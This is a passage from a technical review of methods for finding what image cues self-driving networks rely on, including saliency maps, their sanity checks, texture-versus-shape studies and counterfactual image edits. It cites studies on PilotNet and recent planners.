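Each network received a different image, so the differences may come partly from the scenes. Testing all three networks on the same images would be a fairer comparison.

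The driving tests in the same study are more informative. The cone-avoiding network drove without intervention with 20, 10 or no cones on the track. On the empty track, it must have used something else to steer, no matter how strongly its feature maps responded to cones. The race-track network drove without intervention only when the direction of the simulated light shifted by no more than 14 degrees one way or 1 degree the other. It therefore probably relied partly on shadows or brightness, which Samak and colleagues don't mention when describing its feature maps.

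### Selected pictures and measurements

Most of the cues so far come from images that the researchers selected. For PilotNet, the main exception is a test on 200 images. Shifting the marked regions sideways changed the steering almost as much as shifting the whole image, while shifting everything else had a much smaller effect. This is good evidence that the marked regions matter together, but the test moved them all at once, so it doesn't show how much lane lines, cars or grass each contribute. The team also widened each region by 30 pixels, so the regions included some of their surroundings.

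Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, studied a steering network with an attention step that gives each part of the image a weight. The network gave high weights to lane markings, guardrails and vehicles ahead. When Kim and Canny blanked out the highly weighted regions one at a time, 62% of the regions in one set of recordings and 58% in another had no real effect on the steering. PilotNet's maps use a different method, so these percentages don't apply to them directly, but the results are a good reason not to treat a cue as established just because a picture highlights it.

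Recent work still uses selected examples. *Mask What Matters* (2026) compares two scenes. The predicted path ended 0.71 metres from the correct one in a scene with clear lane markings, and 7.36 metres away in a washed-out scene. The paper attributes the larger error to the faint markings, which is plausible, but with only one scene of each kind, a sharper bend or poorer light could also be responsible.

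One of the best-measured cues is a flaw in the simulator's images. In mid-2019, PilotNet's results in simulation kept improving while its driving on real roads became less stable. Bojarski and colleagues found that the network was using distortions from the simulator's image warping to follow the path of the car that made the recording.

To measure the effect, they recorded the same highway twice, once with the human driver near the left edge of the lane and once near the right. A network that steers by the road should take the same position in both simulations, but one that steers by the distortions moves left and right with the human. A network that drove half a metre off-centre on each side when the human had driven one metre off-centre scored 50%. Networks trained on human paths often scored above 50%, while those trained on labelled lane centres scored below 5%. The effect also appeared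 in artificial images of perfectly flat ground, so the network could apparently use pixel differences that people can't see.

*Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models* (Farsang and Grosu, 2026) compared saliency maps for 1,600 pairs of summer images and 1,600 pairs of winter images, where each pair was the same image with and without added noise. Some network designs produced much more stable maps than others. But even with a sample this large, stability doesn't show that the marked features are relevant, because a map that marked the same irrelevant fence every time would also be stable.

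### Texture or outline

PilotNet's maps highlighted grass, but they don't show whether the network used the grass's texture (the fine, repeated pattern of the blades) or the outline where the grass meets the road. The difference matters when snow covers the grass but leaves a visible edge, or when a strip of dirt replaces the grass. Researchers have debated whether networks rely on texture or outline mainly in image classification, where a network only has to name the object in a picture.

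Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made images whose shape and texture conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. They showed 1,280 of these images to people and to networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, while ResNet-50, a standard network, chose it 22% of the time. The team then trained the same design on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer helped identify the object. Its share of shape choices rose to 81%.

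Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raised three objections to this test. The supposed textures also contained colours and pieces of outline. They covered the background as well as the object, so they took up more of the image. And people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to go by shape.

Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. When they smoothed away fine texture but kept the main edges, ResNet-50 retained 80% of its normal accuracy. When they cut each image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces, it retained 83%, but with a 6-by-6 grid it retained only 28%, compared with 76% for people. They concluded that the network depends mostly on local shape, meaning small pieces of outline, and much less on texture. A ResNet-50 trained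 with more modern methods retained 62% after the 6-by-6 shuffle, so this dependence isn't fixed by the network's design.

Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that the shuffle creates artificial edges where the pieces meet, and that these may confuse a network regardless of the lost shape. The two studies contradict each other less than their titles suggest, because a network can prefer texture when the cues conflict and still do well without it. Burgert and colleagues' test is the better guide to what happens when a cue disappears, for example when snow covers the grass. The conflict test is closer to a road where a repair seam runs in one direction and the lane line in another.

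The percentages don't carry over to driving, because they depend on the task and the training. Burgert and colleagues found that the same ResNet-50 design relied more on colour in medical images and more on texture in satellite and aerial images. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) tested vision-language models, which many driving models now build on. Changing only the input images moved the share of shape choices between 8.4%, when image pieces were shuffled, and 89.5%, when noise was added. A driving model might therefore use different cues in grainy night-time images than in daytime ones.

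Some methods for testing image classifiers also work on driving networks. An investigator can smooth the texture in a road image, or turn the image grey, and see whether the steering changes. Shuffling the parts of the image doesn't work, because the result has no correct steering angle to compare against, whereas a shuffled picture of a cat can still be labelled "cat". A conflict test would need something like a painted line that bends left beside a grass edge that bends right, and the steering output would show which one the network follows.

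Nobody seems to have published such a comparison of texture and outline for a network that steers. The closest is *On the Influence of Shape, Texture and Color for Learning Semantic Segmentation* (2024), which includes real and simulated street scenes. It tests segmentation networks, which label every pixel as road, car and so on, after training them on images that keep only some of the shape, texture and color cues. Among the versions that kept shape, the one based on object contours mostly gave the best results. Texture was more useful in the CARLA driving simulator than in real photographs, so a network trained in a simulator may learn to rely on it too much. The cues ranked in much the same order for convolutional networks and transformers. But the ranking may not hold for a driving model, because steering, unlike segmentation, doesn't require categories.

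### Road edges in human steering

People also steer by road edges. Land and Horwood (1995), in *Which Parts of the Road Guide Steering*, distinguish two tasks on a winding road: matching its curvature and keeping the right distance from the lane edges. When drivers in their experiments could not see the near part of the road, they steered smoothly but in the wrong position. They kept their position much better, but steered less smoothly, when the far part was hidden instead. According to *Cycling around a Curve*, drivers travelling faster than 12 metres a second judge curvature from the road more than one second ahead and their position in the lane from the road about half a second ahead. At 20 metres a second, those distances are more than 20 metres for curvature and about 10 metres for position.

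In *The role of gaze and road edge information during high-speed locomotion* (2011), Kountouriotis, Floyd and colleagues cite evidence that the screen's refresh rate may have caused these results. In their own experiments, nine people steered round simulated bends while one or both road edges faded or disappeared. Steering got worse as the edges faded. When one edge was missing, people shifted their position, and the shift depended on which edge remained and where in the lane they were supposed to drive. This suggests that people normally use both edges. Some networks may not, since saliency maps in *Enhancing Accuracy and Robustness of Steering Angle Prediction with Attention Mechanism* (2022) show a steering network sometimes responding to only one side of the road.

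People also use movement across the whole scene. In a University of Leeds experiment, researchers made the textured ground on either side of a simulated road move faster or slower than the driving speed, and drivers' steering followed the average speed of the two sides (Medical Xpress, 2016). *Processing of complex traffic scenes for effective steering and collision avoidance* describes this kind of image motion as the main source of information in human steering. The original PilotNet received one image at a time, so it couldn't use motion and must have used road edges differently from a person, even when both relied on the same edge.

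Comparing saliency maps with eye tracking requires particular care, because people use things they aren't looking at. *Systematic Observation of an Expert Driver's Gaze Strategy* found that an expert driver looked mostly at the far road, and it cites evidence that experienced drivers can monitor the near road with peripheral vision. A saliency map that marks the near lane lines could therefore disagree with a map of a driver's gaze even if the network and the driver both use those lines. Some gaze data also come from people who watched recordings in a laboratory. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) points out that it is hard to know whether their gaze would be safe in real driving, since they weren't controlling the car.

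Agreement with human cues is still mildly reassuring. Road builders paint and maintain lane lines for human drivers, so a network that uses them relies on something more permanent than a banner or a distortion in the training images. But many roadside edges run parallel to the lane, so we should expect some agreement whatever the network uses. A map that highlights sensible features doesn't show which of them controls the steering, or what the car will do when that feature disappears. A person who loses sight of one road edge can use the other or slow down, but a network that depends on one edge may follow the next similar edge, even if it leads off the road.

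## Mapping which parts of an image affect the output

To find out what a driving network responds to, investigators usually start with a saliency map, because making one requires only the trained network and one image. But saliency methods measure different things, and some don't use the steering output at all.

### VisualBackProp

Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016), in *VisualBackProp*, presented the method behind PilotNet's maps as a debugging tool fast enough to run while the car drives. It combines all the convolutional layers because each has a drawback on its own. The deep layers should respond mainly to what matters for the output, but their feature maps are coarse. The shallow layers have sharp maps, with a lot of irrelevant detail. The method has four steps:

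1. In each layer, average all the feature maps, after the network has set negative responses to zero. This leaves one map per layer.
2. Enlarge the deepest averaged map to the size of the map in the layer below. Each value goes to every position that its filter covered, and where the copies overlap, they add up.
3. Multiply the enlarged map by the averaged map of that lower layer, position by position.
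4. Enlarge the product and multiply it by the next layer's map, and so on down to the image. Then rescale the result to run from 0 to 1.

Suppose the deep layer has two feature maps of 2 by 2 values. The first has rows (4, 0) and (6, 0), and the second has rows (2, 0) and (2, 2). Their average has rows (3, 0) and (4, 1). The shallow layer's averaged map is 4 by 4, with a lane line on the left and a fence down the right-hand column. If the deep filters don't overlap, enlarging the averaged deep map copies each of its values into a 2 by 2 block. For brevity, the example stops at the shallow layer.

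| Row | Shallow layer | Deep layer, enlarged | Product | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 2, 0, 1 | 3, 3, 0, 0 | 0, 6, 0, 0 | 0, 0.75, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 2, 0, 1 | 3, 3, 0, 0 | 0, 6, 0, 0 | 0, 0.75, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 2, 0, 0, 1 | 4, 4, 1, 1 | 8, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0.125 |
| 4 | 2, 0, 0, 1 | 4, 4, 1, 1 | 8, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0.125 |

The top half of the fence disappears because the deep layer doesn't respond there, and the bottom half is faint. The lane line stands out.

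None of these steps uses the fully connected layers or the steering output. If the car's steering were determined only by the 2 in the bottom right corner of the second deep map, the steering would depend on the fence and not the lane line, but the saliency map would be the same. It would also be the same if someone scrambled the weights of the fully connected layers and the car steered at random.

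Bojarski and colleagues give a theoretical argument for why the map should still track what each pixel contributes. They treat the network as a system of channels through which each pixel's brightness flows. A pixel *X* contributes to the last convolutional layer along many paths:

contribution of *X* = γ(*X*) × Σ over paths of Π over connections of *w* × *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Here γ(*X*) is the pixel's value, *w* the weight of a connection, *a* the activation of the neuron it leads to, and *b* the amount that this neuron's bias takes away. They show that VisualBackProp computes something similar:

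map value of *X* = *c* × γ(*X*) × Σ over paths of Π over connections of *a*

The constant *c* is the same for all pixels, so the real difference is a factor of *w* / (*a* + *b*) for each connection. Bojarski and colleagues say this factor matters little in practice when the filters are small, because each pixel then has few paths.

This argument isn't very convincing, because having few paths doesn't bring the missing factors close to 1. Some weights are also negative, so a pixel can suppress a response that the map shows it supporting. Bojarski and colleagues left open whether the two formulas rank the pixels in the same order. Both formulas also stop at the last convolutional layer, so they leave out the fully connected layers that follow.

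The better argument for the method is that training shapes all the layers together, so the convolutional layers should learn to respond mainly to what helps with steering. When Bojarski and colleagues drew maps for one image at six points during training, the marked regions gradually concentrated on the lane markings. PilotNet's pixel-shift test also supports the method, at least for the marked regions as a group.

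VisualBackProp's main advantage is speed. On a laptop graphics card, one map took 2.0 milliseconds, compared with 24.6 for layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that starts from the output. Bojarski and colleagues compared the two methods' maps only by eye and judged them very similar. *VisualBackProp for learning using privileged information with CNNs* (2018) applies VisualBackProp to residual networks, in which some connections skip layers, by treating each block of layers as one. VisualBackProp doesn't directly apply to a plain vision transformer, which has no stack of shrinking feature maps to multiply.

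### Gradient, relevance and attention maps

The table lists the main alternatives. *F* is the number that the investigator wants to explain, such as PilotNet's 1/r.

| Method | Formula | Cost for one image | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | size of ∂*F* / ∂*x* for each pixel *x* | One forward and one backward pass | Where would a tiny change alter *F* most? |
| Grad-CAM | positive part of Σₖ αₖ*A*ₖ, where αₖ is the average of ∂*F* / ∂*A*ₖ over feature map *A*ₖ | As above, but the backward pass stops at a deep layer | Which regions contain deep features that raise *F*? |
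| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | *R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*a*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *a*ₖ*w*ₖⱼ) × *R*ⱼ | One forward pass and one modified backward pass | How much of *F* does each pixel account for? |
| Attention rollout | *T*ₗ = ½ (*S*ₗ + *I*) × *T*ₗ₋₁ | One forward pass and some matrix products | From which patches could information have reached the output? |

A network with two input pixels shows how the gradient map differs from LRP. Let *F* = 3*x*₁ + *x*₂, with *x*₁ = 0 and *x*₂ = 2. The gradients are 3 and 1, so a gradient map marks the first pixel more strongly. LRP starts with the output, 2, and passes it back in proportion to what each input contributed, which gives 0 and 2. The first pixel could be a dark patch of road that contributes nothing to the steering now, but where a painted mark would make the car turn.

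Gradient maps are often noisy. SmoothGrad reduces the noise by averaging the maps for many slightly altered copies of the image. The gradient can also be close to zero for an important feature, if the feature is already so strong that a little more or less makes no difference. Integrated gradients deals with this by adding up the gradients along a series of images that runs from a blank one, *x*′, to the real one:

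(*x* − *x*′) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + *t*(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x* d*t*

Both need one backward pass per image, so they cost dozens of times as much as a single gradient map.

Grad-CAM is popular for classifiers but awkward for steering. One of the two networks in *VisualBackProp* takes an image 640 pixels wide, and its last feature maps are 17 values wide and one value high. A Grad-CAM map from that layer could locate a feature to within about 38 pixels horizontally, but it couldn't separate a lane line from a car above it. Grad-CAM also drops negative values. If right turns are positive, the map shows only what pushes the steering to the right, and the investigator has to draw a second map for −*F*. Finally, the car may need to turn right when a lane line is near the left of the image and left when one is near the right. If the gradient for a lane-line feature is +0.1 in the left half and −0.1 in the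 right half, the average αₖ is zero and the lane lines disappear from the map.

In LRP, *a*ᵢ is the activation of neuron *i*, *w*ᵢⱼ is its weight to neuron *j* in the next layer, and *R* is a neuron's relevance, the share of the output *F* assigned to it. The relevances of all pixels add up to *F*, apart from what the biases absorb. On a straight road *F* is close to zero, so the relevance for turning right and the relevance for turning left must nearly cancel, which a map of absolute values would hide.

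This bookkeeping breaks down in transformers. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) attributes the problem to the attention weights and a normalisation step, which both depend on the image. Some versions of LRP therefore hold the attention weights fixed and follow only the content that tokens pass on. The resulting maps can't explain why the model attended to one place rather than another. If a billboard drew attention away from a pedestrian, the map might not show the billboard's role.

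Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all layers. *S*ₗ holds the weights in layer *l*, and the identity matrix *I* represents the content each token keeps. The formula doesn't contain *F*, so rollout gives the same map for steering and for braking, a flaw it shares with VisualBackProp. A large weight also doesn't guarantee a large effect. A token with weight 0.9 and content 0 contributes nothing, while one with weight 0.1 and content 10 contributes 1. This may partly explain why most of the highly weighted regions that Kim and Canny blanked out had no real effect.

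*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on eight image classifiers. The methods' rankings on convolutional networks did not reliably hold for transformers. Attention rollout gave stable maps but located objects poorly, and it could be computed for only one of the seven transformer designs. A method's success on PilotNet is therefore not a good reason to choose it for a 2026 planner.

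### Scrambling the network's weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. In the first test, they replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and redrew the maps after each step. A map that explains the trained network should change a lot. In the second test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

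Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative values at each layer on the way back, produces unusually crisp pictures. Adebayo and colleagues found that its maps barely changed when all the model's weights were replaced with random ones, whereas plain gradient maps did change. They judged that Grad-CAM also passed this test, although by one of their similarity measures its maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of guided backpropagation. Results for integrated gradients were mixed. The correlation between the original and new signed maps fell to about zero almost as soon as layers were randomized, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the picture after several blocks of layers had random weights.

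Some of the maps strongly resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a trained model at all. A tiny network shows how this can happen. It slides the filter (−1, 0, 1) along a row of pixels, sets negative responses to zero and adds up the rest. For the row

40, 40, 40, 40, 200, 200, 200, 200

the gradients are 0, 0, −1, −1, 1, 1, 0, 0, so the map marks only the edge. With the arbitrary weights (1, −3, 1.5), the gradients are 0, 0, 1, −3, 1.5, 0, 0, 0, and the map still marks only the edge. The gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby filter positions are active, and this pattern is the same throughout a uniform area but changes at an edge. Adebayo and colleagues worked this out for a network with one convolutional layer and suggest that something similar may hold for deeper ones.

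An edge-like map is especially misleading in driving because the strongest edges in a road image are often lane lines, kerbs and the outlines of cars, which are the features an investigator hopes to see. A simple edge detector would highlight them too, and its output would look like proof that the network had learned to drive sensibly. The highlighted lane lines in PilotNet's maps are therefore weaker evidence than the absence of the crosswalk line, which an edge detector would have marked.

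### Replies and later tests

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argued that the choice of images had affected the results of earlier sanity checks. If a picture contains one centred object, any saliency method may highlight that object for both a trained and a random network. Yona and Greenfeld placed two pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a certain group. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the relevant picture for the trained network, but both pictures for a random one. An equivalent test for driving would use a frame in which the lane line and another strong edge diverge, as at an exit ramp.

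*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) raises a more serious objection. It proves that a map of pure noise gets close to the best possible score on a common similarity measure, because two noise maps have nothing in common. Noisy gradient maps may therefore score well just because they are noisy. The paper also shows that scrambling the upper layers leaves a lot intact. By its theorem, if one group of channels has values at least five times as large as those of another group of the same size, the weaker group has at most about a 6% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger one. A faithful map should then keep marking many of the same places.

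Binder and colleagues blurred the highest-scoring patches of each image and measured how far the classifier's score fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did clearly better than plain gradients, the reverse of their ranking in the randomisation test. Binder and colleagues conclude that the randomisation test can show whether scrambling a model's weights has any effect on a map, but shouldn't be used to rank methods that pass.

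Later researchers tried to repair the test. Hedström et al. (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, proposed one version that averages out noise and another that avoids similarity measures by asking how much more complex the map becomes when all the weights are random. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) gives the formula for the second:

(complexity with random weights − complexity with trained weights) / complexity with trained weights

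If the complexity rises from 2.0 to 2.6, for example, the score is 0.3.

Newer methods can have the same problem. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) scrambled the last three fully connected layers of a classifier and found that the maps from one new relevance method barely changed, with similarities of about 0.99 and 1.00. Plain gradient maps scored between 0.19 and 0.42. VisualBackProp would score exactly 1 on this test because it doesn't use those layers. But *Playing the Network Backward* shows that similar maps can come from different calculations. The routes along which relevance travels back through the network could differ clearly between trained and scrambled weights, even when the final maps looked alike.

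The original test is still worth running to rule out maps that stay the same when every weight is randomized, since those maps can't show what the network learned. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls passing this test necessary but not sufficient. These studies used image classifiers, so a method that passed in them may not pass on a network that steers.

### How maps go wrong in current driving models

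Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, drew relevance maps for two recent planners, GTRS and iPAD, which score many candidate paths and choose the best. They used a form of LRP that traces one internal feature at a time back to the camera images, and list several ways the results can mislead.

A feature may depend on the weather, the lighting or the layout of the whole scene rather than on one part of the image, but LRP still has to assign its relevance to individual pixels. Other features mark everything except a certain object, and only when that object is present. If the object were a cyclist, the map would highlight the road and the buildings even though the feature depended on the cyclist.

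Penalty scores can make these maps easy to misread. GTRS has separate outputs for criteria such as collisions and traffic lights, and a high score means the planner predicts no violation. The traffic-light score is highest when there is no traffic light in the scene, so a map for that score has no red light to highlight. Motzkus and Bernhard recommend looking at the images with the lowest scores instead. They also suggest that future models score violations directly and invert the result afterwards.

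The way software assembles the input can also produce false patterns. GTRS receives an image that shows two moments side by side, so a single car ahead appears twice. Motzkus and Bernhard found one feature that marked the first copy and another that marked the second. Someone who didn't know how the image was assembled might report two cars. The seam between the two halves could also act as a sharp vertical edge that isn't on the road.

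Filter stride, the number of pixels a filter moves at each step, can itself create a pattern in the map. In GTRS, overlapping stride signals produced high relevance in the centre of the image, which may have hidden the real signal. VisualBackProp's enlargement step shows how this can happen. With PilotNet's 5 by 5 filters and a stride of two, a pixel well inside the image lies under nine, six or four filter positions, while a corner pixel lies under only one. Even if the first layer responded equally everywhere, the final map would have a fine checkered pattern and dark borders. Transformer maps can similarly show the grid of patches or, in designs that restrict attention to local windows, the window borders. Averaging maps from several transformed copies of an image can suppress the patch grid.

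Rescaling every map so that its brightest point is 1 adds a further risk for models that also receive the car's speed and recent path, because the map looks just as definite when the model hardly uses the camera. The gradients for the different inputs are therefore worth comparing before rescaling. Motzkus and Bernhard found no measurable gradient from iPAD's output to its rear camera, and removing that camera left the internal features unchanged. This result is more useful than most heatmaps because the claim is clear and a second test confirmed it.

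### A procedure for the first map

1. Choose one number to explain. For a steering network, this is the steering output. For a planner, use the difference in score between the chosen path and a specific alternative, such as stopping. For a penalty score, start with a frame where the score is low.
2. Draw a signed gradient map, averaged over noisy copies of the image. It depends on the chosen output, works for both convolutional networks and transformers, and reacts to scrambled weights. Then draw an LRP map for comparison, since LRP did better when Binder and colleagues blurred the marked regions. VisualBackProp is useful for scanning hours of video from a convolutional network, but not as the only evidence.
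3. Draw the same maps for a copy of the network with random weights in every layer, and run a plain edge detector on the image. Whatever appears in all of these pictures says little about what the network learned.
4. Repeat the maps for a uniform grey image and for the original shifted by a few pixels. Patterns that appear on the grey image, or that stay in place when the scene moves, are probably artefacts.
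5. Use frames chosen in advance, including some with strong edges that shouldn't affect the driving, and report how many show the same result.

After these checks, an investigator could report that the steering output was more sensitive to small changes along the left lane line than elsewhere in 80 of 100 frames, and that this pattern did not hold with random weights. The map alone doesn't show that the network follows the lane line, or that the car would leave the lane if the paint were missing.

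## Changing the image to test what the map shows

If a saliency map marks the left lane line, an investigator can change the line in a copy of the image and run the network again to see whether the steering changes. This is called a counterfactual image edit. The edit should change only one thing, but most real edits change more, for instance by leaving a visible seam, so it is hard to show that the intended change caused the difference in steering.

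### PilotNet's shift test

In NVIDIA's test of PilotNet's saliency maps on 200 images, mentioned earlier, Bojarski and colleagues selected the pixels in each image where the map exceeded a threshold and widened these regions by 30 pixels. They then shifted only the widened regions, only the rest of the image, or the whole image by a range of distances to the left and right, and took the median change in 1/r over all the images.

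Shifting the salient regions had almost as much effect as shifting the whole image, and far more than shifting the background. The effect grew in proportion to the shift. Bojarski and colleagues concluded that their method finds the regions that matter most for steering.

The whole-image shift was useful because it provides a scale. A change of 0.001 in 1/r is hard to interpret on its own, but it is large if moving the entire image changes the output by 0.0011. The steady increase also supports the test, because the steering would probably not have followed the shift so closely if the network had only been reacting to the seams.

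The main weakness is that Bojarski and colleagues don't report how much of the image the widened regions covered. They widened the regions by 30 pixels on each side, a distance they chose by trial to allow for the large patches that deep layers respond to. But in the 209 by 65 pixel images that some versions of PilotNet received, a single marked pixel halfway up the image would grow into a square 61 pixels wide, and four such pixels, spaced well apart, could cover more than 90% of the image. Moving the "salient regions" would then be nearly the same as moving the whole image, regardless of which parts the network used. Moving random regions of the same total area would have shown whether this was a problem, but the paper reports no such control.

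The altered images were also unlike anything in the training data. A road edge that crosses the border of a moved region breaks off and continues a few pixels away. When a real car drifts sideways, nearby parts of the road move further across the image than distant ones. Shifting everything by the same number of pixels looks more like the view from a car that has turned slightly, so the test may not tell us much about how PilotNet keeps its position in the lane. The median over 200 images could also be the same even if up to 99 of them showed a different pattern.

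### Blanking out one region at a time

Kim and Canny tested each marked region separately, which NVIDIA's team did not do. They expected their network's attention step to mark many irrelevant places, because it has to pass on anything that might matter. A bush may get a high weight because it stands where road signs often stand, and the later layers then detect that it isn't a sign.

Kim and Canny divided the attention map into regions by scattering 500 random points over it, with more points where the weights were higher. A program grouped points that were close together in position and time and drew an outline around each group. Kim and Canny then set every pixel inside one outline to zero and measured how much worse the predicted steering became. If it didn't get worse, they removed the region from the map. The shares mentioned earlier, 62% and 58% of regions without a real effect, come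 from this test.

Measuring the loss of accuracy can miss real effects. Suppose the human driver steered straight ahead, and blanking a region of the image moves the network's output from one degree left to one degree right. The error is still one degree, although the output changed by two. To find out what the network uses, an investigator should measure the change in its output.

Blanking one region at a time also misses regions that can substitute for each other. A network might steer by the right lane line when the left one is missing, and by the left when the right one is missing. Each line would then seem irrelevant when blanked alone, even though the network needs at least one of them. The 62% and 58% are therefore the shares of regions that the network could do without one at a time, and some of those regions may matter in combination.

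### Blurring, blanking and filling in

Setting pixels to zero creates a black patch with its own edges. The table shows what three edits do to a painted stripe on asphalt and how the edge filter (−1, 0, 1) responds to each.

| Edit | Pixels | Filter responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40, 40, 200, 200, 40, 40 | 160, 160, −160, −160 |
| Blur (average of three neighbours) | 40, 93, 147, 147, 93, 40 | 107, 54, −54, −107 |
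| Blank with zeros | 40, 40, 0, 0, 40, 40 | −40, −40, 40, 40 |
| Fill with asphalt | 40, 40, 40, 40, 40, 40 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Blurring a lane line leaves a fainter stripe in the same place, so it is a poor way to remove the line. It is useful for testing whether a network needs fine detail, such as the texture of grass. Blanking the line, or painting it black, turns the bright stripe into a dark one. A network that responds to the edges of both bright and dark stripes could keep following it, and the investigator would wrongly conclude that the paint didn't matter. On a bright concrete road, the black patch would have much stronger edges than the paint had and might look like an obstacle.

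Only filling the area with asphalt removes the stripe. For larger objects, investigators use inpainting software, which fills an outlined region with plausible background. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes an early use of object removal, in which removing random objects from a scene could change a model's decision from "Stop" to "Go". But removal only shows whether an object matters, so to find out whether a traffic light's colour matters, an investigator has to keep the light and change its colour.

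### Searching for the smallest change that flips a decision

So far the investigator has chosen what to change. A program can also search for a small, realistic change that reverses the model's decision, which may reveal cues that nobody suspected. It needs an image generator *G*, which turns a list of numbers *z* into a street scene, and looks for the *z* that minimises

decision error(*M*(*G*(*z*)), target) + λ × distance(*z*, *z*₀)

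Here *M* is the driving model, the target is the opposite decision, and *z*₀ is the list of numbers that reproduces the original image. The first term pushes the model towards that decision, the second keeps the scene close to the original, and λ sets the balance between them. Searching over pixels directly would usually find a pattern too faint for people to see, which can flip the decision without explaining it.

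Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues built such a program, described in *STEEX*. The program keeps every object's outline fixed and changes only the appearance of each class, such as cars, road or buildings. They used it on a network that decides whether a car can move forward. The program often changed the colour of a traffic light or switched a car's brake lights on or off. When it could change only the traffic lights, turning them green flipped one decision to "move forward" even though a stopped car blocked the way. Red or green gleams on the fronts of buildings could also flip the decision. The supplement to *STEEX* adds that some edits slightly altered the road's texture, which may be another misleading cue.

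*OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2022) removed the restriction on layout. Its generator describes a scene as 40 blobs, each with a position, size, shape, angle and style, so the program can move, add or remove objects. For a network that decides whether the car can go left, the program found that moving a parked car closer or painting a double line on the road changed the answer. In another scene, the car ahead seemed to have its brake lights on, but the network did not output "stop". Adding a second vehicle with its brake lights on changed the output to "stop", which surprised the researchers.

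Zemni and colleagues also tested whether such edits help people understand a network. They trained a network to decide whether the car could turn right, but deliberately gave it a flaw, so that cars on the left also affected the decision. Twenty people saw example images with edits that flipped the decision, and twenty others saw the same images without edits. On new images, the first group predicted the network's decision correctly 70% of the time, compared with 52.5% for the second group. When asked what they had understood about the network, 65% of the first group mentioned the left side, and nobody in the second group did. This is good evidence that the edits are useful, although about a third of the people who saw them still missed the flaw.

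There are two reasons for caution. First, the search almost always succeeds (in more than 99.5% of cases for *STEEX*), so a flipped decision doesn't show that the cue matters often on real roads. The finding about building fronts, for instance, needs a second test with ordinary coloured lights on buildings. Second, both programs explained networks that choose between labelled decisions, a simpler task than steering or planning a path.

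In *SAFE*, Samadi, Shirian and colleagues object that generators of this kind often work with features chosen by the user rather than those the network relies on. They propose using saliency to guide the edit. This may make the search more efficient, but an edit guided by a saliency map cannot independently test that map.

### Removing pedestrians and other objects

The largest recent studies again remove a chosen object from real camera images. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) removed a pedestrian from each scene by inpainting and reran six published driving models. An independent detector found the pedestrian in every original image but in only 8.5% of the edited ones. To measure the effect of inpainting alone, the team also pasted inpainted patches on empty road. These had 5 to 17% of the effect of removing a pedestrian, so most of that effect came from the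 pedestrian's absence.

But the effect was small. For comparison, Yang and colleagues darkened each image, tinted it blue and added noise to imitate night. Removing the pedestrian moved the planned path only 23 to 47% as far as this did. They argue that lighting shouldn't affect the correct plan. That is debatable, since a careful driver may slow down in the dark, but three of the models planned to drive 12 to 37% faster.

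A planned path can also move in the wrong direction. In 246 scenes from Singapore, Yang and colleagues compared each plan with where the pedestrian later walked. Of 121 cases in which the plan moved noticeably, clearance from the pedestrian increased by at least half a metre in 43 and decreased by at least that much in 42. An investigator who measured only how far the path moved would have counted all 121 as responses to the pedestrian.

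The most worrying result concerns 787 cases in which the plan made without the pedestrian came within a metre of the pedestrian's later position. With the pedestrian visible, the models clearly avoided the pedestrian in only 15 of these cases, or 1.9%. In most of the 787 cases, Yang and colleagues had replaced the car's speed with 4 or 8 metres a second, because the recording car had usually been standing still. For a model that receives several frames, such as AutoVLA, the new speed then contradicts the images. However, this doesn't seem to explain the result, because at the recorded speeds the models clearly avoided the pedestrian in only one of 53 cases.

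In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) studied models that write out their reasons before they plan a path. They removed the object that a model had named as its reason, which meant erasing it from every frame of every camera that showed it. For Alpamayo-1.5, this took 1,332 outlines for 157 objects, an average of more than eight per object.

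Five people rated three object-removal programs on a five-point scale. The best one averaged 4.61, against 3.65 and 3.40 for the others, partly because it also removed shadows, reflections and glare. Manalu and colleagues then discarded any scene that still showed signs of the removed object, such as the red glow of a car's tail lights. As a reference, they measured how far the planned path moved when they blanked the cameras. Like PilotNet's whole-image shift, this allows comparison between models that react to images to different degrees. They found only a weak connection between the models' stated reasons and their planned paths.

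### Turning a green light red

Gagvani and colleagues edited only the front image given to their trajectory scorer and kept the past four seconds of the car's motion and the route instruction the same. In the example mentioned earlier, the planner was going to drive on until they changed the green light to red. In another scene, adding a stop sign shortened the planner's path.

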